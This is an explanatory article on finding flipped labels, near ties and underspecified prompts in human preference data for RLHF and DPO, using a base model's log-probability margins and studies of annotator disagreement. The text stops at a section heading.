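# Diagnosing label noise and underspecified prompts in human preference data from a model's margins

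## Preference pairs and the assumption that labels are reliable

Human preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of language models use these data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that trains a model towards the responses people prefer. RLHF suits tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. However, the labels can be unreliable. Some are mistakes, some reflect a choice between responses of nearly equal quality, and some depend on how the rater interpreted an ambiguous prompt. Rereading a whole dataset to find these cases is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to score both responses with a base model, meaning here one that has not yet been trained on preferences, and first review the pairs where the difference in scores contradicts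 the label or is close to zero.

### What a pair records

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with the letter g. The chosen poem opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. The rejected poem opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks the rule with its first word. Anyone can check this label by looking at the first letter of each sentence. If the prompt didn't include the rule, the label would be a matter of taste.

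Most pairs have no such rule to check against. Lambert also points out that "chosen" marks only the better response in the pair, and both responses may be correct or both wrong.

In the standard procedure, a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations writes two responses to each prompt, and a human rater states which one is better. Many interfaces also record how strong the preference is. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater has to choose. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary label before training, which gives slight and strong preferences for A the same label.

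This difficulty appeared when the method was first used on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked raters to compare responses because people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale. Raters picked the best of four texts, and the researchers sent 5% of the queries to five different people to measure agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on sentiment and summaries, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Four-way choices are harder than two-way ones, so these figures do not give an error rate for pairs. But Ziegler and colleagues explained that the queries had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the outputs were similar, and that people who understood the task the same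 way still disagreed. That explanation also applies to pairs.

Repeated labels would expose such disagreement, but few datasets have them. In one of the four human-preference datasets used in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), most comparisons had a single labeller, so the study could use only the small subset with two or more. *Whose Gold?* (2026) likewise reports that few corpora preserve several annotators' labels. It uses one exception, MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. HelpSteer2 is another, with three to five annotators for each of its roughly 12,000 pairs, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). Other datasets usually have only one label per pair, which makes it impossible to tell a careless label from a considered one.

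Many teams now use no human raters. Lambert notes that most of the popular datasets for training directly on preferences contain labels from a strong language model. These labels have errors too, because model judges have their own biases, such as favoring long answers. The training methods treat human and model labels the same way.

### From labels to rewards

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some account of how quality produces a label. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each response a number, its reward $r$, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

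$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both rewards does not change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

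The model allows for disagreement. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, interpret the probability as the chance that a person picked at random prefers A. Under that interpretation, a gap of 1 means that 27 people in 100 would choose B, and none of them has made an error. A single label is then one draw from this distribution, which is a problem when a method has only that draw to go by.

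The older way to use the labels is to train a reward model. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces one number for each prompt and response, and train the model to score chosen responses above rejected ones. They minimise the average over all pairs of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label under the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss for the pair is 0.31; with the scores swapped it is 1.31. Developers usually make one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

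Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model can itself play the part of the reward function. The reward of a response becomes the change in its log-probability since the start of training, times a constant $\beta$. Write $\Delta(y)$ for that change, where $y$ is a response to the prompt $x$:

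$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. Putting $\beta\Delta(y)$ in place of the reward in Bradley–Terry gives the DPO loss for a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. After some training, the values are −42 and −50. The chosen response's log-probability has fallen by 2 and the rejected one's by 12, a difference of 10, which $\beta$ scales to 1. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31 even though the model is now less likely to write either response. Lambert reports that this happens often in DPO, because the loss rewards only a wider gap.

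### Why a wrong label trains as hard as a right one

If $m$ is the whole quantity inside the logistic function, the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$ and its slope with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The size of that slope measures how strongly a pair pushes its own margin up.

| $m$ | Probability given to the label | Loss | Push, $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
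| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The gradient shrinks as $m$ grows but never reaches zero, so no finite value of $m$ minimizes the loss. The loss does not depend on whether the label is correct, so if the two responses were swapped, it would train the model toward the opposite preference in the same way.

The model and its reference are identical at the start of training, so $m$ is 0 for every pair. Pairs with a clear preference, pairs with no clear preference and mislabelled pairs therefore all start with a push of 0.50. In the numerical example above, the reference model initially favoured the rejected response by 2, but this did not affect the loss because DPO counts only movement away from the reference.

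Later in training, the weighting can give mislabelled pairs more influence than correctly labelled ones. Suppose the model has learned from many good pairs to prefer accurate answers, and is then trained on a pair whose label favours the inaccurate one. Its $m$ might be −3, against +3 for a comparable pair with a correct label, so the mislabelled pair gets about twenty times the weight. Rafailov and colleagues designed this weighting to concentrate training on pairs the model ranks wrongly, and it does so as intended when the labels are correct. Their experiments suggest that the weighting matters, since a version without it could make the model degenerate.

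Repeated labels would limit the margin $m$. If 100 people judged one pair and 80 preferred A, the combined loss would be lowest at $m = \log(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39, and raising $m$ further would increase it. An even split would hold $m$ at 0. With one label, the observed share is always 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry needs an infinite reward gap to match a preference that looks certain, and that the best policy under the loss then never produces the rejected response, however strong the penalty for leaving the reference model. A true preference of 0.8 can easily look like 1 when there are only a handful of labels.

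The same problem arises with a separate reward model, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is less severe in practice. Developers regularise the reward model, so its scores stay well short of infinity, and the language model trained on those scores stays closer to its starting point. DPO loses this regularisation because it has no separate reward model. Other factors still limit its margins. Training stops after one or a few passes over the data, and all pairs share one set of parameters, so correct labels on similar prompts counteract a stray wrong one.

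How much damage remains depends on how many labels are wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the quality of DPO training falls steadily as the share of flipped labels rises. They also give the assumption an exact form. Let each pair have a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1, the probability that its label passes on the true preference, and let the label report the opposite the rest of the time. With $m$ measured in the direction of the label,

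$$P(\text{recorded label}) = w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m).$$

At $w = 0$ the label is reversed. At $w = \tfrac12$ the expression equals one half for every $m$, so the pair carries no information, as in a tie. DPO is the special case in which $w = 1$ for every pair.

### Margins as a second opinion

The quantity $m$ is one example of a margin. In the general definition that Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, uses, a margin is the score a model gives the preferred response minus the score it gives the other:

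$$\text{margin} = s(x, y_c) - s(x, y_r)$$

The score may be a log-probability, DPO's change in log-probability or the output of a reward model. A positive margin means that the model scores the response labeled as preferred above the other, and a negative margin means the reverse. Training methods try to increase the margin, while a diagnosis uses it as evidence about the label and the prompt.

We can expect a model's margins to carry evidence about the labels because a language model has learned a good deal about text before it sees any preferences. If it scores the rejected response far above the chosen one, either the model's scores are wrong or the label is. Some recent training methods already use this. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) rescales each pair's margin during training and treats a large positive value as agreement with the label, a large negative value as a sign of a flipped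 label, and a value near zero as weak evidence either way.

Margins from a model in training have two drawbacks for this purpose. They grow as training sharpens the model, so a fixed threshold flags more and more pairs; Cho and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both rescale them for that reason. The model has also been training on the labels under examination, and may have learned to reproduce the bad ones. A base model avoids the second problem because it has not been trained on those labels. However, it has not been trained to judge quality either, and may favour a response merely because it is short or conventionally phrased.

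Even knowing the true reward difference $d$ between two responses is not enough to identify every flipped label. Luo and colleagues prove that when a pair has a single label, which is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test using $d$ is wrong with probability $1/(1 + e^{|d|})$. That is half the time when $d$ is 0, 27% of the time when it is 1 and 5% when it is 3. Flips are therefore easiest to detect when one response is clearly better, and close calls stay uncertain however good the model is. A base model's margin only roughly approximates $d$ and is on a different scale, so a pair it flags is worth rereading, but the flag does not prove that the label is wrong.

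Suppose a base model gives ten preference pairs margins of −1.2, −0.5, −0.2, −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 2.4, a set small enough to work through by hand. A mistaken click and a vague prompt can produce the same margin, so analysts need a list of the ways a comparison can go wrong before they interpret the four negative values. They next choose the score, which determines what the margins measure. They can then examine the distribution and set a reference for what counts as a large margin in this dataset, such as the 80th-percentile margin, the value below which 80% of the margins fall. The pairs that stand out still have to be sorted into flipped labels and underspecified prompts. Fresh human judgements must confirm that this sorting is better than chance before anyone relabels a pair, rewrites its prompt or drops it from training.

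## What makes a comparison ambiguous

A preference label can mislead for five reasons. The rater may have recorded the wrong answer, or the two responses may be almost equally good. The prompt may have allowed two readings. Raters may have consistently different tastes, and a single rater may answer differently on different days. Each cause needs its own remedy. For example, correcting a label does not clarify a vague prompt. But all five leave the same record, with one response marked chosen and the other rejected.

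### Five causes, with a pair for each

A label flip is a recorded label that reverses the preference the rater held, or would have held with more care. In the simplest case, a rater comparing the goldfish poems sees that the first keeps to the rule but accidentally clicks on the second. Flips can also come from ignorance. In one HelpSteer2 prompt reproduced in *Diverging Preferences*, the user asks about an algorithm for finding a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and one response gives the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who doesn't know the difference could sincerely choose that response and would change their choice after checking it.

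In a near tie, the responses are so close in quality that the label carries little information. For example, the prompt might be "Hello" and the responses "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and "Hello! What can I do for you today?" A rater forced to pick one would choose almost at random, however careful they were.

An underspecified prompt has several reasonable readings, and which response is better depends on the reading. Another HelpSteer2 prompt says "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response introduces itself as a PostgreSQL server and describes its design. The other prints a database command prompt and waits for input. Both follow the instruction under different readings, and one more sentence in the prompt would have resolved the ambiguity for most raters.

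Differences of taste remain even when everyone understands the question the same way. A MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response takes 356 words to list factors to consider, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Some readers want the list and others want the short answer, and each group would probably make the same choice if asked again next week.

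Taste is hard to separate from underspecification, because a user who prefers a short answer could have asked for one. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that many, perhaps most, comparisons depend on context the prompt leaves out. The better answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether the user is a doctor. To study this, they had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which one added context decides the preference and another reverses it. In one example, the user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and which essay is preferred depends on whether the criterion rewards nutritional facts or economic analysis.

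The last cause is that a single rater can score the same answer differently at different times. In PRISM, a dataset of scores that people gave to chatbot responses, one participant twice rated the same neutral answer to the question of whether Kanye is a good role model, giving it 87 out of 100 the first time and 54 the second. If that answer had been paired with one the participant consistently scored at 70, the label would have favored the neutral answer the first time and the other answer the second.

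### How often raters divide, and over what

*Diverging Preferences* gives the most detailed count of these causes. It examined the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 instead of the merged labels. MultiPref raters marked one response as slightly or significantly better, or declared a tie. HelpSteer2 raters scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, so the study derived their preferences from the difference in scores, counting a gap of 1 as a slight preference and a gap of 2 or more as a significant one.

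A pair counted as divided if the raters disagreed about which response was better, unless they all recorded only ties or slight preferences. This exception excludes many near ties. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. Raters had significant preferences for opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

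The researchers then read pairs that had divided the raters to work out why they disagreed. They developed ten categories of cause from 100 randomly drawn pairs per dataset. To check that the categories were usable, three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs per dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6. A pair could have more than one cause, so the shares below add up to well over 100%.

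| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
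| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

Length is the largest source of ambiguity in both datasets, and underspecified prompts account for about a fifth of divided pairs. The refusal rows depend heavily on the prompts. Disagreement between two styles of refusal is common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset designed to test harmlessness, and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. With samples this small, a share of 20% could easily be off by eight to eleven points in either direction.

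These counts show what people could reasonably have disagreed about. They do not establish the study's conclusion that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation mistakes. The table's error row covers pairs in which a response contains a mistake that some raters missed or took less seriously. The table has no row for careless clicks, which a coder could not have detected by reading the pair afterwards. When two raters disagree about a long answer and a short one, the coder will find the difference in length, even if one of the raters pressed the wrong button. The shares therefore put no upper limit on the flip rate.

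In the second half of the study, the researchers tested whether reward models' outputs reflect disagreement among raters. They trained models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once on majority labels and once on every individual vote, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.79 when raters agreed on a winner and 0.66 when most of them called a tie, so the reward gap tended to be smaller for near ties.

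Small reward gaps did not identify the pairs that divided raters. The study ranked pairs by the size of the gap, treating a small gap as a sign of division. It scored the ranking by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly drawn divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly drawn pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every vote should have helped, since conflicting votes pull the gap towards zero, but models trained this way scored 0.44 and 0.49. Two larger public reward models, tested only on MultiPref, scored 0.49 and 0.40.

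Models that predict a spread of rewards did better. One version gives each response a mean and a variance, so it can represent a response that some people love and others dislike. It reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 and was just as accurate at picking the preferred response. Another predicts the whole distribution of scores from 1 to 5 and reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are modest, but they suggest that the text of a pair holds some information about whether people will disagree about it, and that a single reward gap loses this information.

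In the running example, the pair with a margin of 0.0 might be a near tie, but raters might still disagree about the pair with a margin of 2.4. The finding gives no reason to assume that contested pairs have margins near zero, though it concerns reward models trained on preferences, and a base model's margins could behave differently.

Language models used as judges show the same weakness. With a widely used judging prompt, they declared a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided raters, 73% of those on which raters agreed on a preference, and 43% of agreed ties. On HelpSteer2 the rates were 57%, 65% and 52%. When prompts were underspecified, judges consistently preferred responses that covered several readings, which averaged 8.5 out of 10, to responses that asked the user what they meant, which averaged 6.9. A dataset labelled by such a judge would contain firm labels on pairs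 that divide people, and its labels on underspecified prompts would favour responses that cover several readings.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Two raters who disagree may each still have a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data contain genuine preferences, by comparing scores that one person gave to the same item or to very similar ones. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. These are scores for single items, so the inconsistency rates do not translate directly into rates of flipped labels on pairs.

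In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 comparisons were inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper reports 20% (136 of 683) in its main analysis but 55% (24,138 of 43,933) in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, and these rates are hard to reconcile. The rate for the median PRISM rater, 56%, is closer to the second. Inconsistency is evidently common in PRISM, but the paper does not establish how common.

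The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which a PRISM rater scored the same prompt and response from the same model more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion to report, and they put 25 of the 44 cases in that category. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form from whatever seems important when they answer. The neutral answer about Kanye belongs here, because a reader can see it as balanced on one day and evasive on another. Four cases looked like misreading, including one in which the chatbot had only repeated the user's words and the rater scored it 47 one time and 1 the other. The remaining case looked like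 a real but unsettled opinion.

The researchers assigned these categories by judgement, partly from the type of content, which helps explain why they classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Because they started from contradictory scores, the proportions do not show how many ordinary labels reflect no opinion.

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar prompts from it. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, and 17% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average rating also differed by 15 points between these two prompts, so what looks like one rater's inconsistency may reflect a difference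 that raters as a group saw and the researchers did not. On the four pairs where one prompt was clearly worse, 8% of ratings went in the wrong direction by more than 15 points.

In PluriHarms, raters' contradictions apparently did not cancel out over many raters, as random ones would tend to. Raters with above-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. PluriHarms measured inconsistency differently, as the variance of a person's ratings within a harm theme relative to that of random groups of the same person's ratings. A rater who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme would also have a high variance, so some of the removed raters may have been discerning rather than erratic.

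Ghafouri and colleagues report that the contradictions persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which suggests that better screening for inattention would not eliminate them. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the contradictions. Other tasks show a similar level of inconsistency. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks.

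### Three models of a misleading label

To reason about these causes with numbers, we need to write down how each one produces a label. The simplest model assumes that raters have a true preference and that some fixed share of labels is then reversed. Let $p$ be the probability that a rater truly prefers response A, and let $\varepsilon$ be the flip rate. Then

$$P(\text{label favours A}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

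The first term covers raters who prefer A and whose labels are recorded correctly, and the second covers raters who prefer B and whose labels are flipped. The equation is the same as Luo and colleagues' reliability model, with $\varepsilon = 1 - w$. Under uniform flips, $\varepsilon$ is the same for every pair, which moves observed preferences towards an even split. At a flip rate of 0.1, a unanimous preference appears as 90% and a 70% preference as 66%.

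Conservative DPO (cDPO) builds this assumption into training. Its push on a pair is the ordinary DPO push minus $\varepsilon$. Unlike the ordinary push, it reaches zero at a finite margin, where the model gives the label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that margin is about 2.2.

A uniform flip rate is convenient but implausible, since a tired rater is more likely to mislabel a pair of long technical answers than the goldfish poems. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the rate depend on the pair. Its method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), estimates $\varepsilon$ with a logistic regression on three kinds of features: the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the model, and the rewards DPO implies for them. For each kind, the regression uses the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them.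 Swapping the responses doesn't change these values, so the estimate depends on how difficult the pair looks and not on which response the label favours. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model.

The effect on a suspicious pair is large. With $p$ now standing for the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded label, the push becomes

$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}.$$

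Plain DPO gives a mislabelled pair with a margin of −3 about twenty times the gradient weight of a correctly labelled pair with a margin of 3. If the estimated flip rate $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 for both, FA-DPO gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.04, a ratio of about three to one. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the weight is zero, and above 0.5 it is negative, so the model learns the opposite of the recorded label.

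Xu and colleagues reversed between 10% and 40% of the labels in two datasets and tested whether the trained models ranked clean pairs correctly. With 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback reversed, a Llama-3.1-8B model ranked 65% of pairs correctly when trained with DPO and 79% when trained with FA-DPO. For the much smaller Pythia-1B, the figures were 52% and 71%. But the flips were artificial. The researchers removed pairs with similar quality scores, then used a logistic model on the same kinds of features to choose which labels to reverse. The results show that a method can learn flips when they follow visible features of the text. They don't establish whether human mistakes follow those features closely enough, although FA-DPO also did somewhat better than DPO on UltraFeedback with no flips added, at 73% against 68% for Pythia-1B.

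Flips are also likely in close comparisons. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates raters who judge which of two preferences is stronger and who make more errors when the strengths are similar. It divides the difference in strength by a temperature before applying the logistic function. Doing the same with the reward difference in an ordinary pair shows why error is hard to tell from indifference. A reward difference of 1 at a temperature of 2 gives a probability of $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, which is the same probability careful raters would produce if the difference were 0.5.

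Neither flip model fits the PostgreSQL prompt, where nobody made a mistake. Pitis and colleagues treat a prompt as a partial description of what the user wants. A rater first infers an intent $i$ from the prompt $x$ and then compares the responses under that intent. Averaging over the intents that raters infer gives a mixture of readings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sum_i P(i \mid x)\;\sigma\big(u(i,A) - u(i,B)\big).$$

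Here $u(i,A)$ is how good response A is for someone with intent $i$. Each intent can have a clearly better response even when the average over intents is close to one half.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, generalise this to any hidden context, meaning anything that affects the label but is not an input to the reward model. The hidden variable may be how the rater read the prompt, who the rater was or which criterion applied when the data were collected. It may also be random error in the rater's estimate of quality, so ordinary noise is a special case of the same equation.

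They also prove that standard reward learning combines hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each response by how often it beats the others and ignores how strongly people prefer it. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from users who mostly have high incomes and do not want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If seeing the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and 20% better off by 10, the average user gains 1.2 units, yet 80% of the labels train the chatbot to leave the information out.

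### The same split from different causes

Each of the five causes can produce the same split, such as 60 out of 100 raters choosing response A and 40 choosing response B.

| Cause | Assumption | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 90% truly prefer A, and the flip rate is 0.375 | 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.60 |
| Near tie | A reward difference of 0.405 and no flips | σ(0.405) = 0.60 |
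| Underspecified prompt | 60% read it in a way that favours A, 40% in a way that favours B, and each group is unanimous | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 |
| Lasting taste | 60% always prefer the style of A, 40% the style of B | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 |
| Self-contradiction | Every rater picks A on 60% of occasions | 0.60 |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes would learn a reward difference of 0.405 in every case. That value is right only for the near tie. With label flips, the true preference of 90% for A corresponds to a difference of 2.2, so the fitted value is far too small. With an underspecified prompt, no single value is right, because A is much better for some users and much worse for others.

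Many other combinations give the same numbers. A true preference of 70% with a flip rate of 0.25 also produces a 60:40 split, as does a unanimous preference with a flip rate of 0.4. Collecting more votes would measure the 0.60 more precisely but would not show what caused it. A theoretical review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cites a similar general result that when raters differ in what they want, pairwise comparisons alone cannot recover the distribution of their preferences, and researchers need rankings of at least three responses. Asking the same people the same question again, or asking how they understood the prompt, would separate some of the causes.

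When each pair has only one label, the data doesn't show even the 60:40 split, and the recorded label looks as firm as the one on the goldfish poems.

### Whether to call disagreement noise

Votes alone do not show why annotators disagree, so researchers have had to choose how to interpret disagreement, and for a long time they treated it as error. Xu and Jurgens trace this approach to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene. The method assumes that each item has one true but unobserved label, and it estimates that label together with each annotator's error rate. Any vote against the true label therefore counts as the annotator's mistake.

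Critics answer that many items have no single true label. In *Position*, a paper on human label variation, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) distinguish errors, such as carelessness or misread instructions, from legitimate differences of judgement. Better guidelines and training can reduce the errors. The differences reflect real ambiguity and plurality of values, and the paper argues that datasets should preserve them for their own sake, even when this doesn't make a model more accurate. Such differences appear even in tasks that once seemed objective. When asked whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence that says the same of technological advances, 82 annotators said yes, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. The paper doesn't count ties as such variation, because raters who all declare a tie agree with one another. It also concedes that nobody can yet reliably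 separate errors from legitimate variation.

A question can have two defensible answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Malaysian study, gives the example of asking when the country became independent. This can refer to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. In the study, 20 people marked responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people, so choosing a single winner discarded an answer that a majority accepted.

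That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If three people each accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support. The percentage is therefore as consistent with indiscriminate approval as with real plurality. The written reasons participants gave, some of which appealed to local or cultural considerations, support the argument better.

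Calling some disagreement noise requires showing that people change their answers when they have better information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) relabelled a set of human-verified pairs in several ways and measured agreement with the verified labels. Unaided humans agreed on 81% of objective items and 76% of subjective ones, while language models alone agreed on 75% and 63%. When humans worked with a language model and the process also retrieved relevant examples, human agreement rose to 93% and 84%. The verified labels came from the same project, which may favour annotation done in a similar way. Even so, the 12-point gain on objective items suggests that a good share of the unaided labels on those items were correctable mistakes.

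If one person gives an identical greeting both 10 and 100, a clash of values between social groups cannot explain the difference. Xu and Jurgens report that gender, race and politics affect judgements of toxicity or hate speech, but that demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreement between people on less socially charged tasks. They suggest separating systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not.

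*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels and models the remaining disagreement as legitimate variation. But inconsistent labels are not necessarily errors. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different attribute decides each comparison.

The evidence suggests that much disagreement in preference data is legitimate, but that correctable mistakes are common enough to be worth finding, especially where one response is verifiably better. "Noise" fairly describes a label that the rater would change after checking the facts, or that the same rater reverses for no reason, but not the labels of the 40% who read a prompt differently. In a dataset with one label per pair, an honest minority view and a misclick can look the same, and a base model that has learned the majority's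 preferences may score against both labels. Reversing every label the model scores against would therefore remove minority preferences along with the mistakes.

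## Computing a base model's margins

A language model can score text it did not write. Given a prompt and a response, it outputs a probability for each token of the response (a token is a word or part of a word), based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole response:

$$\log \pi_0(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

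Here $\pi_0$ is the base model and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response $y$. Scoring a dataset requires one forward pass per response and no generation, so it takes less compute than one epoch of training on it.

### From a pair to a number

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a base model that gives access to its token probabilities, which usually means one with open weights.
2. Put the prompt in the format the model expects.
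3. Compute the log-probability of each response.
4. Subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score.
5. Store the margin together with both log-probabilities and both lengths in tokens, so that an analyst can later switch between total and per-token margins without running the model again.

Many released chat models are unsuitable because they have already had preference training. The fine-tuning demonstrations can also be a problem. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that some developers fine-tune on the chosen responses from the same preference dataset before preference training begins. Such a model may favour those responses because it was trained on them, whatever their quality. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models this way, agreement with the labels did not rise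 significantly, but a model that was not trained on the responses is still the safer choice.

The right format for a model fine-tuned on conversations is its chat template. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) give the prompt the "user" role, add a marker that opens the model's turn, and close each response with an end marker. A model that has only been pretrained may have seen few such markers, so plain text is often better.

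The format affects the size of margins more than their sign. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, scored 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, with and without the chat template of the Qwen2.5 models. The template nearly doubled the 7B instruct model's average per-token margin, from 0.35 to 0.69, but raised the model's agreement with the labels only from 77% to 78%. For the four base models, the average margin grew by 9% to 24%, and agreement changed by less than one percentage point. A fixed threshold could therefore flag different pairs if the template changes.

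At the third step, only the response's own tokens should count. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains models to check actions on graphical interfaces, sums over every response token, including the first one and the end marker, and leaves out the prompt and any padding. Including the end marker also usefully lowers the score of a response that breaks off mid-sentence, because the model gives a low probability to stopping there.

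Excluding the prompt's tokens from the score matters most when the score is a per-token average. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares responses by perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, computed over the prompt and response together. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −300, and two responses of 40 and 20 tokens both average −1.5 per token. Averaged with the prompt, the longer response scores −360/140 = −2.57 and the shorter one −330/120 = −2.75. The longer response scores 0.18 higher only because its extra tokens move the average further from the prompt's −3 per token. The paper's measure is the chosen response's log-perplexity minus the rejected one's. Higher perplexity means lower probability, so a high value of this measure corresponds to a negative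 margin here.

### Four kinds of margin

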